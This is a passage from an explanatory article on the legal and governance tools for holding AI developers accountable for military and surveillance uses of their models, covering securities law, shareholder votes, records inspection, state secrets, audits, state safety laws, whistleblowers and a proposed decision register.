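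Courts have also let investors sue over warnings that describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed such a claim over Facebook's warnings about misuse of its users' data. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had such lawsuits in mind. Stanciuc reports that they wrote that the company's positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians.

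### When a promise about military limits becomes misleading

Securities law also covers statements outside official filings if they are false or misleading, material, and made knowingly or recklessly. The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked, partly over a security statement on its website. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but in 2024 a federal judge let the fraud claim based on it proceed. The SEC dropped the case in 2025. A developer's usage policy is also written for customers, but the developer can't assume that only customers may rely on it.

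Four statements that a developer might make run from fairly safe to dangerous:

- "We oppose mass surveillance." Courts usually consider this kind of claim too vague for an investor to rely on.
- "Our usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent." This can be true and still mislead, if the Pentagon's contract overrides the policy and the company doesn't mention it.
- "No customer may use our models for mass surveillance." This is false if a contract allows any lawful use and some mass surveillance is lawful.
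- "No customer has used our models for mass surveillance." On a classified network the developer usually can't know, and an executive who says it without any basis may be reckless.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that advertises limits on military use therefore runs more legal risk than one that never does, which gives developers a reason not to publicize their limits. Secrecy compounds the problem, since the SEC's rule on classified information lets a company leave out a secret but does not permit a false statement. A company that can't correct a claim without revealing something classified should stop making the claim.

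An investor would have the most trouble proving that the claim was material, because so little revenue comes from the government. The best evidence might be that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its classified agreement, which suggests that military terms can matter to the much larger consumer business.

### Shareholder votes

Stockholders can put proposals on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Most of these are advisory, so the board could ignore even one that passed. These are the latest known results on military or surveillance uses:

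| Company | Request | Result | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on whether gaps in data oversight could let Google's products assist surveillance, censorship or profiling | 6 percent in favor | Existing privacy rules and disclosures are enough |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on conflicts between its responsible-AI policies and its sales to Israel's military and the Department of Homeland Security | No vote | Left the proposal off the ballot |
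| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on how well the company detects misuse of its services | About 26 percent in favor | Opposed |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52.7 percent of Alphabet's votes, so no proposal can pass without at least one of them. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of stock, but the data company estimates that support would have been 18.5 percent without the shares that carry ten votes each. That is probably an upper limit, since the estimate assumes that all of those shares voted no. (PRI, an investor network, puts the official result at 6.03 percent instead of 6.01 because it leaves out abstentions, which Alphabet (2026) counts as votes against.)

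The founders' votes therefore don't explain all of the gap between Alphabet and Microsoft. Microsoft's stockholders voted a few months after journalists exposed Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud, and a specific scandal probably persuades more investors than a general worry about governance gaps. Support for AI proposals in general is falling. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it averaged 7.6 percent in 2026, down from 21.4 percent in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

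Amazon's case is more worrying for outsiders because its board avoided a vote. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS* (2025) reports that the American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked directors to identify "instances of misalignment" between policy and sales. According to a supporting statement on PRI's website, apparently for the same proposal, the Project Nimbus contract bars Amazon from suspending service even if Israel breaks its terms. In February the company said it would keep the proposal off the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

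SEC staff used to review companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, but the SEC stopped reviewing most of them for the 2026 season. In 2025, staff agreed with only five of Amazon's twelve attempts to exclude proposals, and four of the disputed proposals reached the ballot. In the 2026 season, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none came to a vote. Amazon's reasons for exclusions have included "micromanagement", the objection that a proposal interferes too closely in managers' work, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. A stockholder can sue to force a vote, but a small religious investor may not be able to afford it. In a letter listed under PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, some investors instead urged votes against Stonesifer, a member of the committee they held responsible for the omissions.

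Investors who bought Anthropic's stock in its November offering generally have to hold it for at least a year before they can submit a proposal. Even then, the founders can outvote them with their special share. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can opt out of the requirement that most directors be independent. Some investors don't want the company to give in to the Pentagon. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the D.C. Circuit docket.

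Shareholders can't use a proposal to get classified facts out of a company, because the report they request would be public. They could instead request unclassified facts about procedure, such as who approves exceptions to military limits, whether a committee of cleared directors exists and how often it meets. Investors have given such requests little support so far. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI oversight got 3.7 percent of the vote.

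*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits that proposal with getting the company to act before the vote, because Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it in its response to the proposal. The committee more likely resulted from a derivative suit about antitrust violations. To settle that suit, Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to create such a committee and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

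### Inspecting company records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect company records for a proper purpose. Stockholders who want to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it. This standard is low, and press reports can help to meet it. Lawyers use the records to find the specific facts that a derivative suit needs. The plaintiff in the Blue Bell case obtained the board's minutes this way and found that they did not mention listeria.

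In March 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. They can now normally see only the records listed in the statute, mainly minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received for a decision, financial statements and directors' questionnaires about their independence. Emails and text messages are generally excluded. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, so keeping thin minutes now protects a company better than keeping none. To get other records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and present clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

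The records on that list could settle whether Anthropic's directors met between February 24 and 26, and what they read. But a stockholder needs a proper purpose to inspect them, and curiosity is not enough. The stockholder would struggle to show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, because the business judgment rule would probably protect Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. That basis would be easier to show at a company that accepted the terms and kept advertising its old limits.

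Stockholders can learn much less about a classified program through their right to inspect company records. The statute covers the minutes of a committee on classified business, but the company can't lawfully show classified information to a stockholder without both a clearance and a need to know. The stockholder might still get meeting dates, attendees' names and unclassified agenda items. These could help in a suit over a missing reporting system by showing whether the committee met at all.

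SpaceX's stockholders have to use Texas law to inspect the company's records. It generally requires them to have held their shares for six months or to own 5 percent of the stock, and in 2025 Texas limited access to emails.

### Derivative suits and state secrets

A stockholder who gets the records and sues the directors may still be unable to use some of the evidence because of the state secrets privilege. The privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege personally, and a company can neither claim nor waive it.

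The Supreme Court set the rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash sued. The justices did not read the accident report before letting the government withhold it. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and seemed to contain nothing important about the bomber's secret equipment.

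The state secrets privilege has since blocked cases that involved contractors. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who said that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had withheld knowledge they needed to build a stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court found that the courts could not try that argument without exposing secrets, and left each side with the money it already had. If an AI developer and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a secret use had broken their contract, the courts might be unable to resolve that dispute either.

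Only the government can invoke the privilege that can end a suit against directors, and an administration that had just blacklisted the company might choose not to. Directors who had acted properly could also have trouble proving it if their best evidence was a classified memo from a lawyer with a security clearance, although courts usually dismiss a case when secrecy prevents the defendant from presenting a valid defense.

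### *Hepting v. AT&T* and the 2008 immunity law

Congress can end a lawsuit over secret surveillance even when a judge is willing to hear it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in January 2006, a month after the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping became public. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a room in San Francisco where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic for the agency. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case in July 2006, reasoning that the existence of a surveillance program was not secret because President George W. Bush had already confirmed it.

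While an appeal was pending, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. It requires courts to dismiss a suit over a company's help to an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies one of several facts, including that a court had ordered the help, that the company had not helped, or, for the years from 2001 to early 2007, that the president had authorized the program and the company had a written request stating that it was lawful. A judge may check whether substantial evidence supports the certification, but the attorney general can stop the judge from revealing which fact was certified.

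Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar suits in 2009. An appeals court upheld the main part of the law in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. AT&T's customers never got a ruling on whether the company had acted illegally.

The special protection for the years after September 11 does not cover new programs, but the immunity for help given under a court order or certain official certifications remains. It covers communications companies and others whom surveillance law can require to assist, so a developer that merely sold a model might not qualify. It is also unsettled whether the immunity would stop stockholders from suing directors, since their complaint would be about how the directors ran the company. A board whose staff will help with surveillance should insist on a written statement of the program's legal basis before the work starts, because Congress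 could most easily protect the phone companies that had such papers in 2001.

### Outside auditors and state safety laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later, on January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Microsoft and Amazon have classified agreements with the Pentagon but are not among the six companies.

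No known published term extends these audits to classified networks. The auditors would need security clearances and an official need to know, which only the government whose use they were examining could grant. The administration spent February trying to remove Anthropic's limits on military use, so it has little reason to help an auditor enforce them. An auditor without a clearance could still check who approved each military exception, whether public statements match the unclassified contract terms, and whether directors receive the reports the company says they do.

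According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI committed to the same step. Most employees can't see classified work, so this access would not by itself let evaluators see it.

Three states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

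Several provisions of California's law have nearly the effect of a blanket exemption for military customers, although the law contains no such exemption. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

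Neither of the two limits that Anthropic defended fits this law well. Mass surveillance can harm millions of people without killing anyone, so it generally falls outside the definition. An autonomous weapon could kill more than 50 people, but the exclusion would apply if the operation was lawful, and the facts needed to show that it was unlawful would probably be secret. New York and Illinois may define some terms differently. But no state can grant an auditor a security clearance or authorize a company to reveal federal secrets, so none of the three laws can open a classified deployment to inspection.

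#### Protection for whistleblowers

California law protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This requirement may be the most useful part of the law for a board, because directors receive the information whether or not an executive chooses to pass it on.

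California's whistleblower law does little for employees doing classified work. It usually wouldn't cover a concern about surveillance, and no one may send classified information to a state attorney general who isn't cleared to receive it. Reporting to a cleared federal inspector general is safer. California law might then protect the employee's job, but it can't protect the security clearance the work requires. New York's act does not appear to add whistleblower protections, and no state law could authorize the disclosure of classified information.

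Federal whistleblower law fits better, because it bars defense contractors from punishing employees who tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain others about violations of law related to a contract. A separate statute covers intelligence contractors. Neither statute lets an employee give classified information to someone without clearance. Congress wrote the defense statute for contracts and grants, so employees working under an "other transaction" agreement, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic signed, might have to argue that it covers them.

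### A public register of decisions

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed two documents that a developer could publish without waiting for a new law or for its competitors. A governance map would list who can stop a model's training or release, who can override that person, and which body must be told of the override. A register would record each important decision before the company acts on it. Each entry would say who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The company would add the outcome later.

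Rosenbacke and colleagues want a register that covers every defense and intelligence program that uses a frontier model. They write that classification should apply "to the content, never to the existence of the record". The public would see only a summary, with the name of the person who decided but not of those who objected. An independent supervisor would read the rest.

That rule could work for the classified agreements the Pentagon has announced, but not for special access programs whose existence is secret.

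| Part of the entry | An announced classified agreement | A program whose existence is secret |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its date | Public | Cleared directors admitted to the program |
| Who decided | Public | The same directors |
| Whether anyone objected beforehand | Public, as a yes or no | The same directors |
| Whether the company can stop the service | Public, unless the agency has classified that term | The same directors |
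| What happened afterward | Mostly secret | Secret |

Even an anonymous entry could expose a secret program. If a developer's register grew from eight classified entries to nine in a month with no announcement, a foreign intelligence service would know something had started. The company could publish a yearly total instead, but only if the agency agreed the number was harmless. The rule needs an exception for secret programs. A committee with security clearances would keep those entries and ask the agency every year whether it can release any.

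The plan also depends on a supervisor who does not yet exist. For military work, the supervisor would need the customer's permission to read the full record, which would give the customer some control over the supervision. An agency's inspector general already has that access but has no duty to protect a developer's limits.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They concede that a governance map shows outsiders where to apply pressure, and that their paper does not prove the measures would work. They support the measures largely by analogy with fifty older practices, from juries to product recalls. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could profit if it were widely adopted.

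Anthropic's case offers an answer to the concern about pressure, since Hegseth already knew to press Amodei. If a map had shown that only the full board could remove a military limit, he would have known that persuading one executive was not enough.

A modest version would cover only changes to a developer's military limits and the signing of announced agreements. Anthropic's entry for February 26 would record who decided to refuse, whether the directors had reviewed the decision, and whether anyone had objected. OpenAI's entry for February 27 would record the same information about its decision to accept. Neither entry would need to include secrets, and together they would tell the public much of what it still doesn't know about the two boards.

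Company lawyers would probably resist even that. Stockholders can ask to inspect any record that goes to the directors for a decision, and a written objection that directors ignored is useful evidence for a plaintiff. But thorough records can protect directors, as they did in the 2026 Boeing case. A register would create the most legal risk for a board that received a serious objection and never answered it.
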